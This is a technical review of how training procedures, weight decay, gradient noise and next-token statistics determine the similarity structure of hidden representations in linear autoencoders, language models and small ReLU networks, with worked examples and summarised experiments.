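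Bao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature at the minimum, and for typical data this bound grows quickly with the number of hidden units. In tests on synthetic data with 1,000 input dimensions, networks with large hidden layers did not come close to the right rotation within 50,000 passes through the data. This failure is hard to detect from the reconstruction error. Convergence was much faster when each update included a term that explicitly rotates the hidden layer.

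This slowness affects claims about individual units much more than claims about similarities, which equal penalties already fix.

### Gradient flow never changes the imbalance

Without a penalty, the starting weights matter. The exact results are for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let G be the derivative of the error with respect to the product W₂W₁. The weights then change at the rates

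dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ

By the product rule, W₁W₁ᵀ changes at the rate −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ − W₁GᵀW₂. The same calculation for W₂ᵀW₂ gives the same two terms, so the imbalance

C = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

stays constant throughout training. The argument holds for any two-layer linear network whose error depends only on the overall map, whatever the data.

With weight decay, C is no longer conserved. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, the same calculation gives dC/dt = −2λC, so the imbalance shrinks exponentially and the network depends less and less on the starting value of C.

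Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, used the conservation law to calculate how the starting weights of a linear autoencoder stretch its final hidden layer. At a solution W₁ = VUᵀ and W₂ = UV⁻¹, let M = VVᵀ. Then W₁W₁ᵀ = M and W₂ᵀW₂ = M⁻¹, so

M − M⁻¹ = C

Each eigenvalue c of C therefore corresponds to an eigenvalue m of M with m − 1/m = c. Multiplying by m gives m² − cm − 1 = 0, and the positive root is

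f(c) = (c + √(c² + 4))/2

VᵀV has the same eigenvalues as M. The hidden layer multiplies squared lengths along k perpendicular directions in the space of principal components, each by one of these eigenvalues, so it multiplies lengths by their square roots.

| Imbalance c | Factor for squared length, f(c) | Factor for length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.41 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

These factors can greatly change the similarities. Consider two inputs whose components along two principal directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). If C is zero, their hidden activities are perpendicular. If one run multiplies squared lengths by 2 along the first direction and by ½ along the second, the inner product becomes 2 − ½ = 1.5 and each squared length becomes 2.5, so the cosine is 0.6. A run with the two factors swapped gives a cosine of −0.6, although both runs reconstruct every input in the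 same way.

C determines the sizes of the factors but not which principal components they affect, because V can still include an input-side rotation that depends on the path of training.

### Why more data does not help

The starting weights determine C, and gradient flow never changes it. Shi and colleagues prove that two runs from independent random starts almost surely have a centred kernel alignment below 1, even if both find a perfect minimum. The runs would match up to rotation and scale only if their lists of factors were proportional, and this has probability zero when the starting weights are drawn from a continuous distribution and there are at least two hidden units. The theorem also bounds the probability that two runs nearly match. This bound depends on the test inputs and the distribution of starting weights, but not on the training samples.

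Changing the training procedure does help. Since f(c) differs from 1 by at most |c|, small starting weights keep every factor close to 1. Tying the weights, so that W₂ = W₁ᵀ throughout training, makes every factor exactly 1. Weight decay gives the slightly unequal factors that Kunin and colleagues derived, and these depend only on the data and the penalty.

All these solutions still share the subspace of principal directions. Runs on the same sample will therefore match under a measure that ignores every invertible transformation of the hidden layer, but differ under one that compares distances or angles.

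### Tests on linear autoencoders

Shi and colleagues tested the theorem on autoencoders with 16 inputs and four hidden units. Four directions in the data had variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1.5, and the other twelve had a variance of 0.2. For pairs of runs, they checked on 256 new inputs whether the hidden layers gave each input the same ten nearest neighbours, whether they gave the same distances apart from overall scale, and whether their centred kernel alignment was at least 0.99. They allowed a small tolerance, fixed in advance, for the neighbours and the distances.

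Without a penalty, none of the 48 pairs agreed on any of these measures, whether each run had 256, 4,096 or 65,536 training examples. None of 500 pairs agreed when the runs trained on the exact distribution, equivalent to infinite data. With weight decay, tied weights or small starting weights, at least 47 of 48 pairs agreed when each run had 4,096 or more examples. With 256 examples, no procedure produced agreement on neighbours or distances, because each run had its own sample and the samples differed too much.

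The following results are for infinite data. The stretch ratio is the largest factor by which squared length changes, divided by the smallest such factor. The table gives the median ratio across runs.

| Training | Stretch ratio | Pairs with the same neighbours | Pairs with the same distances | Pairs with alignment of at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, very small steps | 4.66 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
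| Adam | 1.54 | 13 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 172 of 500 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 1.19 | 164 of 500 | 12 of 500 | 322 of 500 |
| Weight decay | 1.03 | at least 488 of 500 | at least 488 of 500 | at least 488 of 500 |

The theory predicted stretch ratios of 4.67 for gradient descent with very small steps and 1.03 for training with weight decay. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. The theorem covers neither method, because finite steps change C. Both methods brought the stretch ratio much closer to 1 than gradient descent with very small steps did, but not close enough for reliable agreement.

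Breaking the conservation law therefore does not by itself select one solution. Gradient descent with larger steps and no random batches changed C by a median of 53%, but no two runs agreed.

Shi and colleagues predicted that the average disagreement at 65,536 examples would fall within the 95% interval for infinite data, but for distances and alignment it fell just outside. This was a poor test, since they had calculated beforehand that it would pass only about 46% of the time even if the true averages were equal. When they compared runs with the same starting weights, the disagreement was almost identical with 65,536 examples and with infinite data.

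### Tests on image classifiers

Shi and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks on images from CIFAR-5m, a pool of five million small pictures. Each network ended in two linear layers with nine hidden numbers between them, so an invertible matrix could change those numbers without changing the outputs, provided the last layer compensated. The researchers counted two runs as agreeing if their hidden numbers differed no more than outputs had differed between pilot runs. They considered agreement reliable if at least 92 of 96 pairs of runs agreed.

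| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| With weight decay, runs agree on distances at 250,000 images | Held: 96 of 96 pairs |
| Without weight decay, runs do not agree reliably on nearest neighbours | Failed at 250,000 images: 96 of 96 pairs agreed |
| Small starting weights make agreement on distances reliable at 250,000 images | Failed: 82 of 96 pairs |
| A balanced start and gradient flow in the last two layers make agreement on distances reliable | Failed: 20 of 96 pairs at 25,000 images and 35 of 96 at 250,000 |

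The nearest-neighbour result is weak evidence about the theorem. The pilot outputs had disagreed so much that two runs passed even if they shared only 16% of their nearest neighbours. The networks had learned different functions, and this difference hid any effect of the last two layers.

Small starting weights failed to keep the imbalance small because training used momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next. The median size of the imbalance grew from about 0.01 to 6.9, not much below the 8.6 reached by networks with ordinary starting weights. With weight decay, the imbalance ended at 0.43.

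To separate the effect of the starting weights from that of momentum, the researchers trained the last two layers with a close approximation to gradient flow. The imbalance then stayed constant and made the hidden distances differ more between runs, as the theorem implies, but this effect was only about a fifth as large as momentum's. Even with a balanced start, the hidden distances differed between runs much more than the outputs did, which is why the last prediction failed. The theorem for a single sample compares networks that compute the same function, and these networks computed different functions.

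Weight decay removed the excess disagreement in distances, although a small excess in centred kernel alignment remained at 250,000 images. Momentum also had a systematic effect, since about 70% of the excess in distances it produced at 250,000 images came from a distortion all the runs shared. Starting weights can therefore influence the similarities in a real classifier, but the optimiser mattered more in these experiments.

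### Finite steps add a penalty on the gradient

Even without weight decay, the randomness of training can determine which solution is selected. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) extends earlier work showing that ordinary training approximately minimises the error plus a small penalty on the size of the gradient.

To second order in η, a gradient descent step of size η on one batch has the same effect as gradient flow for time η on the batch error plus ¼η‖g‖², where g is the gradient of the batch error. The step moves the weights by −ηg. Flow on the error alone moves them by about −ηg + ½η²Kg, where K is the matrix of the error's second derivatives, because the gradient changes along the way. Adding ¼η‖g‖² to the error changes its gradient to g + ½ηKg, and the extra term moves the weights by −½η²Kg, which cancels the ½η²Kg.

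At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of individual examples average to zero, but they need not be zero individually. If the targets contain random noise, the individual gradients remain nonzero and point in different directions, and the penalty is smallest where these gradients are smallest.

For a two-layer linear network, suppose the noise in the targets has mean zero, does not depend on the input, and has covariance Σ. At the best fit, the average squared gradient for one example is proportional to

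E‖x‖² tr(W₂ᵀΣW₂) + tr(Σ) E‖h‖²

where E denotes an average over examples. The first term comes from the gradient of W₁ and the second from the gradient of W₂. If all m outputs have independent noise of the same variance, this is proportional to E‖x‖²‖W₂‖² + mE‖h‖². Braun and colleagues' weight-noise penalty has the same form when both layers have equal noise, so the gradient penalty selects the minimum representation-norm similarities, up to scale. Noise in the targets can therefore have the same effect as noise in the weights.

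For other kinds of target noise, the similarity matrix is proportional to (ŶᵀΣŶ)^½, where Ŷ holds the fitted outputs, so the similarities depend on the noise in the targets as well as on the fitted outputs. In the task with two inputs and two outputs, equal noise gives a cosine of 0.47, as before. If the first output has four times the noise variance of the second, the cosine is 0.56, although the network computes the same function.

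### Why every layer of a deep network agrees

Ziyin and Chuang's *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* extends the argument to deep networks. The hypothesis is that large models trained in different ways come to represent the world in the same way. The theorem concerns two deep linear networks, each placed between fixed invertible matrices that stand for the rest of a larger model. The networks may differ in width and depth, and each may receive its own invertible transformation of the inputs, but both must predict the same noisy targets. If each network minimises the gradient penalty among the solutions that fit best, every hidden layer of one has the same similarity matrix as every hidden layer of the other, apart from scale.

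The proof starts with any hidden layer and inserts an invertible matrix after it and the inverse before the next one. The outputs stay the same, but the gradients of the two neighbouring weight matrices change in opposite ways. The penalty is smallest when

E[hhᵀ] is proportional to E[ggᵀ]

where h is the hidden activity and g is now the gradient of the error with respect to that activity. In other words, the activities and the gradients must vary in the same proportions along the same hidden directions.

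Now let A be the combined map from the original inputs to this layer, and B the combined map from the layer to the outputs. The activity is Ax. At the best fit, the remaining error is just the target noise ε, so the gradient is proportional to Bᵀε. If V* is the true map from inputs to targets and Σx contains the average products of the input numbers, the two maps must satisfy

BA = V* and AΣxAᵀ proportional to BᵀΣB

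Neither condition depends on the layer's position, the network's depth, the fixed matrices or the recoding of the inputs. The conditions determine A up to rotation, reflection and scale, so every hidden layer has the same similarities. The middle layers only rotate and rescale the activity, and the first and last layers perform the rest of the transformation.

The proof describes the solutions with the smallest penalty but does not show that stochastic gradient descent reaches them. Ziyin and Chuang report that experiments on deep linear networks confirm the prediction. But the penalty is weak when the steps are small, and larger batches weaken it further by averaging out the noise. In the autoencoder tests, stochastic gradient descent had not produced reliable agreement after 500,000 steps. Those tests do not contradict the theorem, because it assumes that the remaining error is independent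 of the input, and an autoencoder's remaining error is part of its input.

### When the agreement breaks down

The assumption about target noise is essential. If the remaining error depends on the input, the average squared gradient no longer separates into a part for the inputs and a part for the noise, and the layers need not agree. If there is no noise and the network fits every example exactly, every individual gradient is zero, so the gradient penalty is zero for all exact solutions and does not favor any of them. This is the case in the adding task and the 16-item hierarchy.

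The order of two limits also matters. In the theorem, training first continues until the penalty has had its full effect, and the step size then goes to zero. Taking the step size to zero first gives gradient flow, which conserves the imbalance, so the final weights still depend partly on the starting weights.

Ziyin and Chuang list other cases in which the agreement fails:

- **The targets are recoded.** Recoding the inputs makes no difference, but recoding the targets does. In the two-output example with equal noise, doubling the first output and its noise raises the cosine from 0.47 to 0.71.
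- **Training stops at a saddle.** The network has then learned only some of the directions in the task.
- **The networks receive different information.** If each input has features that the other network never sees, and the targets depend on them, the hidden layers will differ.
- **The error surface is too steep.** Some input recodings place the selected solution where the error rises so sharply that training with finite steps cannot settle there.

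Real models are far from perfect agreement. Ziyin and Chuang cite alignment scores of around 0.2 for them, where the theorem gives 1.

### Balanced gradients and balanced weights

Weight decay also breaks the agreement, because it balances a different quantity. Ziyin and colleagues express the conflict in one equation. If training adds a penalty of γ times the sum of squared weights, then for any two layers i and j, at a minimum of the combined objective,

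η(E‖gᵢ‖² − E‖gⱼ‖²) = 4γ(‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²)

where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the weights of layer i. Without weight decay, the average squared gradients must be equal. With infinitely small steps, the squared weights must be equal. Ordinary training with weight decay ends somewhere in between.

The two conditions can require very different weight norms, as in a network with 100 whitened inputs and one output. The gradient of the first layer is proportional to the whole input vector, whose average squared length is 100. For the average squared gradients to be equal, the first layer's weights must have ten times the norm of the readout's, whereas weight decay makes the two norms equal. The angles between hidden activities are the same in both cases because the inputs are whitened. In the two-output example, however, gradient noise gives a cosine of 0.47 and weak weight decay gives 0.5.

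The same conflict can arise in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their attention layers multiply two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, to determine which words influence one another. As Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, an invertible matrix and its inverse can also be inserted between these two without changing the result.

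In deeper linear networks, the two rules leave different patterns across the layers. In the two-output example with three layers of weights, weak weight decay gives cosines of 0.35 and 0.62 in the two hidden layers, while gradient noise with equal noise in both outputs gives 0.47 in both layers. Comparing the hidden layers of one deep linear network therefore gives some evidence about how training selected among the solutions, which the network's outputs cannot provide.

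## Word and context vectors in next-token prediction

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, or more exactly the next token, which may be part of a word. Its last hidden layer turns the preceding words, called the context, into a vector. The readout contains one vector for each word in the vocabulary, and the inner product of a word's vector with the context's vector is that word's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Since predictions depend only on the inner products, an invertible matrix Q can change the context vectors without changing any prediction, as in the linear networks, provided the word vectors change to compensate. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) nevertheless use the text alone, before any training, to work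 out which similarities the vectors should have.

### A model with free vectors

Zhao and colleagues replace everything below the last layer with a lookup table. Each distinct context has its own vector, which training can set freely. If these vectors are the columns of H and the word vectors are the rows of W₂, the logits are L = W₂H, with one row per word and one column per context. Training minimises

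cross-entropy + ½λ(‖W₂‖² + ‖H‖²)

where the cross-entropy is the average of −log p, and p is the probability the model gives to the word that actually came next. Zhao and colleagues then let λ shrink to zero, which stands in for very long training without a penalty.

The penalty is the sum that minimum representation-norm solutions minimise, so it leaves only rotations and reflections free. If L = USVᵀ, then

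HᵀH = VSVᵀ = (LᵀL)^½ and W₂W₂ᵀ = USUᵀ = (LLᵀ)^½

Only L remains to be found. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words, the objective is a convex function of L and has exactly one minimum for any positive λ. The similarities in this case are therefore task-specific in the strict sense.

### Logits that grow and logits that settle

Take a vocabulary of four words and a text with four contexts. The table shows which words ever follow which contexts.

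| | She drank some | He poured some | They ate some | We bought some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **milk** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **tea** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **bread** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **rice** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues call this the support matrix. It omits frequencies. Suppose milk follows "She drank some" nine times as often as tea does, and the two possible words in each of the other contexts are equally common.

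Under softmax, the ratio of two words' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. After "She drank some", the logit for milk should therefore exceed the logit for tea by log 9, or about 2.2. Bread never follows this context, so its probability should be zero, which requires an infinite gap. No finite vectors achieve the lowest loss, and the logits grow without limit as λ shrinks. Zhao and colleagues prove that they split into two parts:

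L ≈ L₀ + R·L₁, where R grows to infinity

L₀ stays finite and contains the log-ratios among the words that do follow each context. L₁ depends only on the support matrix and satisfies three conditions:

- All the words that follow a context have the same entry in its column, since otherwise the growth would ruin their ratios.
- These entries exceed those of the words that never follow by at least 1. The unit is arbitrary because R sets the scale.
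- Its nuclear norm is as small as possible, because the penalty on the vectors amounts to λ times the nuclear norm of L.

Subtracting each column's mean from the support matrix gives a natural candidate for L₁. In the example, every 1 becomes ½ and every 0 becomes −½, which satisfies the first two conditions. Zhao and colleagues give a test for the third condition, which replaces every singular value of the centred matrix with 1 to get a matrix A. If A is negative wherever a word never follows a context, the centred matrix is the solution.

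To see why, take any matrix that meets the first two conditions, multiply its entries by the corresponding entries of A, and add up the products. The sum can't exceed the matrix's nuclear norm, because no singular value of A exceeds 1. Each column of A sums to zero, so the sum is also at least the total size of A's entries for words that never follow. That total equals the nuclear norm of the centred matrix, so no matrix that meets the first two conditions has a smaller norm. In the example, the singular values are √3 and 1, and the relevant entries of A are −0.29 and −0.5, so the centred matrix passes.

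### The similarities in the example

In the limit, the vectors for "She drank some" and "He poured some" point in the same direction, although the frequencies differ. The vector for "They ate some" points the opposite way. "We bought some" shares one word with each of the others, and its vector is perpendicular to all three.

The word vectors for milk and tea have a cosine of 0.27. Those for milk and rice have a cosine of −1, because exactly one of these two words can follow each context.

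Contexts with the same set of next words can always align in this way. If their columns in L₁ differed, we could swap them without breaking a condition or changing the nuclear norm. The average of the original matrix and the swapped one has identical columns and a norm no larger than before. When every set of k words from a vocabulary of V follows exactly one context, Zhao and colleagues calculate the cosine between two contexts that share s next words:

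(s − k²/V)/(k − k²/V)

Two random sets of k words share k²/V words on average, so two contexts are perpendicular when they overlap no more than expected by chance.

At any finite stage of training, a context's vector still depends on how often each word follows that context. Milk and tea are equally likely after "He poured some", so the vector for that context must be perpendicular to the difference between the two word vectors. The vector for "She drank some" can't be perpendicular to it, because milk and tea aren't equally likely there, so the two context vectors can't align exactly.

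The growing part also comes to dominate very slowly. In the example, the loss exceeds its minimum by roughly e^−R, so a model whose loss is 0.0001 above the minimum has a gap of only about 9 between possible and impossible words. This is about four times the gap of 2.2 between milk and tea. For the first gap to be a hundred times the second, the excess loss would have to fall to about 10⁻⁹⁵.

In the limit, a word that follows a context once in a million times also counts the same as one that follows it half the time. Fitting the rarer word exactly requires a gap of about 14, so a model that stops at a gap of 9 barely separates it from a word that never occurs.

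Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the shrinking penalty is only a heuristic substitute for gradient descent. However, one obstacle from linear autoencoders is weaker here. Gradient flow on free vectors keeps the imbalance HHᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ constant, but the vectors grow, so their starting values matter less and less in the growing directions. This doesn't prove that gradient descent finds the L₁ with the smallest nuclear norm.

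### Tests on small transformers

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on three small data sets. TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories.

| Data | Vocabulary | Distinct contexts | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written sentences | 30 | 16 | 4 layers, 128 dimensions |
| Simplified TinyStories | 104 | about 400 | 4 layers, 128 dimensions |
| 100 stories from TinyStories | 128 | about 100,000 | 12 layers, 256 dimensions |

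For the two smaller sets, Zhao and colleagues computed L₁ numerically and trained until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum. They compared the transformer's table of cosines with the predicted table, using a score that equals 1 for a perfect match. The scores rose towards 1 during training for both contexts and words, but the paper shows them only as curves, without final values. The broad pattern was visible early in training.

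For the largest set, L₁ required too much computation, so they compared the vectors with the inner products of the centred support matrix. This shortcut omits the square root, so it preserves the broad pattern but not the exact angles. In the example above, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.27 for milk and tea. The context vectors again matched well, but the word vectors had no visible structure.

The simplified stories somewhat favour the theory. Zhao and colleagues made extra contexts by substituting synonyms, which ensured that many contexts had exactly the same set of next words.

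Other experiments relaxed the assumptions:

- **Free vectors.** A plain feedforward network with about eight times as many parameters reproduced the coarse pattern but not the fine detail, and its loss stayed about 0.01 above the minimum. When a transformer learned to predict letters from contexts of 1 to 16 characters, contexts with the same ending had similar vectors even if different characters could follow them. The lookup table can't produce this effect, because it ignores what a context consists of.
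- **Width.** With 64 dimensions for 104 words, training was slower, but the context similarities were much the same. Real language models are far narrower relative to their vocabularies.

### Singular vectors as concepts

The singular vectors of the centred support matrix may also have meaning. In the example, the direction with singular value √3 separates drinks from foods, and the other separates milk and bread from tea and rice. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, call such directions concepts and argue that a model learns those with larger singular values first.

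Their proof replaces cross-entropy with squared error and trains the free vectors to reproduce the centred matrix. It also assumes that the starting vectors are small and already aligned with the singular vectors. The strength s of a direction with singular value σ then changes at the rate

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

While s is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2σ, so the time to learn the direction is proportional to 1/σ. In the example, the model learns to separate drinks from foods in about 58% of the time it needs for the other distinction. Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed the same order of learning with cross-entropy but could not prove it. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences about organisms separated animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data and learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

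On larger samples from TinyStories and WikiText-2, with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts each, most single directions made no sense to a human reader. Grouping words by their signs along the first five to seven directions worked better, producing clusters such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. Zhao and Thrampoulidis judged the clusters by eye.

They found similar clusters in GPT-2, a pretrained language model, but this did not test the prediction because the support matrix was too large to compute. They used the singular vectors of GPT-2's own word vectors instead. A general Q would change those singular vectors, so reading them as concepts assumes that training restricts Q to rotations and reflections.

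### When almost every context is unique

Most long contexts occur only once in a training text, so their columns in the support matrix contain a single 1. If each next word is equally common, then under the theory all contexts with different next words are equally dissimilar, whatever they mean. Image classifiers approach this symmetric arrangement late in training, a phenomenon called neural collapse, but language models clearly represent meaning.

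Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) propose in *Structure Before Collapse* that similarity by meaning appears early in training and then fades. In their simplest experiment, each of 800 inputs combined a unique number with a shade of colour and a variant of a shape. They trained a transformer to classify each input as one of eight combinations of colour and shape, such as red circle. The labels did not indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

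Early in training, the similarity matrix nonetheless followed the number of shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. By 10,000 passes through the data, it had moved towards depending only on whether two inputs had the same label. The largest models came closest to both patterns. Two language-like artificial grammars gave broadly similar results, although the similarity by meaning did not always disappear completely.

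The final similarities also depend on the architecture. One model adds up a vector for each input word. Its final similarities depend only on the labels if it rescales the sum to length 1, but otherwise it keeps similarities based on meaning. In the transformers, the label pattern was generally strongest near the readout, while earlier layers could still represent shared attributes. The theory of free vectors describes only the last layer, so it does not predict this difference between layers.

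These models were trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their text only once. Language models' training may therefore end during the early phase.

### Measurements on pretrained models

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, split the variance of vectors near the output of 14 pretrained models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) into three parts: differences among contexts with the same next word, differences among words in the same category, and differences between categories. The categories came from clustering the words' average vectors. In 13 of the models, differences among contexts with the same next word accounted for 79–91% of the variance, and differences between categories for only 4–12%.

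This rules out a collapse in which all contexts before a given word share one vector. The 2024 theory does not predict that collapse, because a word such as "milk" can follow contexts that have different sets of possible next words. Abrahao grouped contexts by the word that came next, not by the set of words that could come next, so the measurements do not test the theory directly.

Frequencies still seem to matter in ordinary models. Abrahao proves that, for categories of two words, the context vectors must stay spread out by some minimum amount if the context affects which word comes next. The milk and tea example above had the same requirement. In the pretrained models, the words within a category were more spread out when the context gave more information about which of them would follow.

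*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also predicts similarities from text, but it uses how often words occur near each other rather than whether one ever follows another. The predicted structure appears in both word-embedding models and deep transformers, and it remains after large changes to those statistics.

The similarities also change during pretraining. In Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints, the categories' share of the variance peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Results from the artificial languages had suggested a steady decline after the early peak, so theories of the early phase and the final limit still leave part of ordinary training unexplained.

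## Comparing networks whose function is known: random walks and a ring of stimuli

Researchers often compare hidden layers to find out whether two networks, or a network and a brain, work the same way. They rarely know the full function of both systems, so they can't check the answer. Two controlled tests avoid this problem because researchers know in advance which networks compute the same function.

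### Random walks through equally good solutions

Braun and colleagues reused the random walks from their noise tests. In each walk, a network with six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs moves through one family of solutions to a task with four training examples. At each of the 100 steps through the least-squares solutions, they shrank every weight by about 0.6%, added a small random number to it, and ran gradient descent until the network fitted the data again. For the minimum-norm solutions, they changed only what the formulas do not fix, mainly the orientation of the activity in the hidden space.

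Every network fitted its four examples throughout its walk. At each step, Braun and colleagues compared the hidden layers of pairs of networks that computed either the same function or different ones.

### Predicting one hidden layer from another

Neuroscientists often judge a model by how well a linear regression on its hidden activities predicts recorded brain activity. The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains. Braun and colleagues applied this method to their pairs of networks and averaged the scores over ten walks.

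On average, R² was only slightly higher when two networks computed the same function. The type of solution affected it more. When the functions differed, least-squares layers were the best predictors, followed by minimum representation-norm layers and then minimum weight-norm layers. When the functions were the same, R² was high if the predictor was a least-squares layer or if both layers were of the same type, and lowest if a minimum-norm layer predicted a least-squares layer.

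Most of this pattern follows from rank. Four random inputs in six dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, and a least-squares layer can preserve that independence, so that its activities H have rank 4. Then H⁺H is the identity, and the linear map H′H⁺ turns H exactly into any other set of activities H′, even random noise. A minimum-norm layer keeps only the relevant directions. With two outputs there are at most two of these, so its rank is at most 2. A linear map cannot raise the rank, so a minimum-norm layer cannot fully predict a rank-4 least-squares layer, even if both compute the same function.

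Braun and colleagues fitted and scored each regression on the same four examples, which makes perfect prediction easy. In a linear network, perfect prediction would still be possible with more examples, because sixteen hidden units can encode all six input numbers, and a layer that keeps them all can be used to predict the hidden layer of any other linear network on any input.

Minimum representation-norm layers predicted other functions better than minimum weight-norm layers. Both have the same rank, so rank does not explain the difference. It may arise because Braun and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so makes the score depend on the scale of the activities.

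### Correlating similarity matrices

For the second comparison, Braun and colleagues computed the distance between every pair of hidden activities in each network and correlated the two lists of distances. When at least one of the networks was a least-squares solution, the correlation fluctuated unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the functions were the same. When both were minimum-norm solutions, the correlation stayed constant. But it was not perfect between a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network, even if they computed the same function, because minimizing the two norms gives different similarity matrices.

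Four examples give only six pairwise distances, and correlations between such short lists vary widely by chance: for two unrelated lists of six random numbers, the standard deviation of the correlation is about 0.45. The size of the fluctuations is therefore particular to this task, but the freedom in the representations that causes them also exists in other tasks.

The adding task shows how badly both measures can mislead. The example uses the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and four networks. The copying adder and the copying subtractor both copy the input into the hidden layer and have readouts (1, 1) and (1, −1), respectively. The minimal adder and the minimal subtractor have the smallest possible weights, so each has one active direction, which carries a multiple of the sum or of the difference. The R² scores are for unpenalized regression.

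| Pair | Same function? | R², second layer from first | R², first layer from second | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying adder, minimal adder | Yes | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Copying adder, minimal subtractor | No | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Copying adder, copying subtractor | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimal adder, minimal subtractor | No | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The only pair with a shared function has a correlation of −1. The minimal adder gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same activity, whereas the copying layer places them furthest apart. The correlation must be 1 or −1 because there are only three distances and two of them are equal, so larger tasks will give less extreme values.

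Almudévar and Ortega recommend predicting each representation from the other and keeping the lower R², because one representation may contain everything in the other and more. This sensibly guards against one-sided matches, but the lower R² still does not measure shared function. In the table, it is 0.25 for the two adders and 0.75 for the copying adder and the minimal subtractor.

### A decoder that stops working

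Braun and colleagues also trained a linear decoder on a network's hidden layer at the start of a walk and then kept the decoder fixed. The decoder's error rose rapidly during the walk, although the network's output did not change.

This failure can happen even if the similarity matrix doesn't change. In the adding task, rotating the copying network's hidden layer by a quarter turn preserves every similarity. But the old readout, (1, 1), now gives 1, −1 and 0 for the three inputs, so it subtracts the two input numbers instead of adding them.

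A wide hidden layer also has many unused directions. A rotation can tilt all the occupied directions by an angle θ into unused ones. A least-squares decoder gives no weight to directions that were unused when it was trained, so its outputs are multiplied by cos θ and are zero for every input at 90°.

This bears on representational drift, in which neurons' responses to the same stimulus change gradually while behaviour stays stable. Neuroscientists have observed it in several species and brain regions. Braun and colleagues conclude that drift need not mean a change in function, because a network can move among equivalent solutions. If the similarity matrix stays constant, researchers can test this explanation by rotating the later activities back onto the earlier ones. The old decoder should then work again.

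They similarly conclude that a change in a network's weights or activities is not enough to show that it has learned or forgotten something, because both can change a great deal without any loss of function. This matters for methods that teach a network several tasks in succession and protect old knowledge by penalising changes to the weights.

### Four units on a ring

In the linear networks, similarities changed because one layer stretched the activity and the next layer compensated. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that a much more restricted change also changes similarities. Their network has rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

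The stimuli are points on a circle, and four hidden units have preferred directions 90° apart. A unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if that angle exceeds 90°. The code is a simple model of neurons in visual cortex that respond to the orientation of an edge. Nothing so far determines where on the circle the first preferred direction lies. Call its angle p, and let it range from 0° to 90°. The hidden activities for two of the stimuli are:

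- Stimulus at 0°: (cos p, 0, 0, sin p)
- Stimulus at 90°: (sin p, cos p, 0, 0)

Both have length 1, and their inner product is sin p cos p. Every pair of neighbours among the stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° has this same inner product. Opposite stimuli always have an inner product of zero.

| Angle p | Similarity of neighbouring stimuli | Angle between their hidden activities |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 90° |
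| 15° | 0.25 | 76° |
| 30° | 0.43 | 64° |
| 45° | 0.5 | 60° |

Each of the four stimuli activates a single unit at 0° and two units equally at 45°. Centred kernel alignment between these two versions is about 0.82 instead of 1.

A linear readout nevertheless recovers the stimulus exactly at every p. The readout is the transpose of the first layer, so each unit votes for its preferred direction in proportion to its activity. Two units with opposite preferred directions w and −w together contribute

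w · ReLU(wᵀx) − w · ReLU(−wᵀx) = w(wᵀx)

because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a for any number a. This is the component of the stimulus along w. The other two units supply the perpendicular component, and the sum is x.

### Why turning the ring does not rotate the hidden layer

Turning the preferred directions by p has the same effect on the hidden layer as turning every stimulus by −p. As the stimulus goes round the circle, the hidden activity follows a closed loop of four quarter-circles in four-dimensional space. Each quarter-circle lies in the plane of two neighbouring units, and the loop bends sharply where one quarter-circle meets the next.

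Changing p slides the stimuli along this loop without moving the loop. At p = 0°, the four test stimuli sit at the corners, and neighbours are 1.41 apart. At p = 45°, they sit at the midpoints of the quarter-circles, and neighbours are 1 apart. Rotations and reflections of the hidden space preserve distances, so none can turn one version into the other. If the loop were a perfect circle, sliding the stimuli along it would be a rotation and the similarities would stay the same. Changing p by 90° does preserve them, because it only shifts each unit's role to the next unit.

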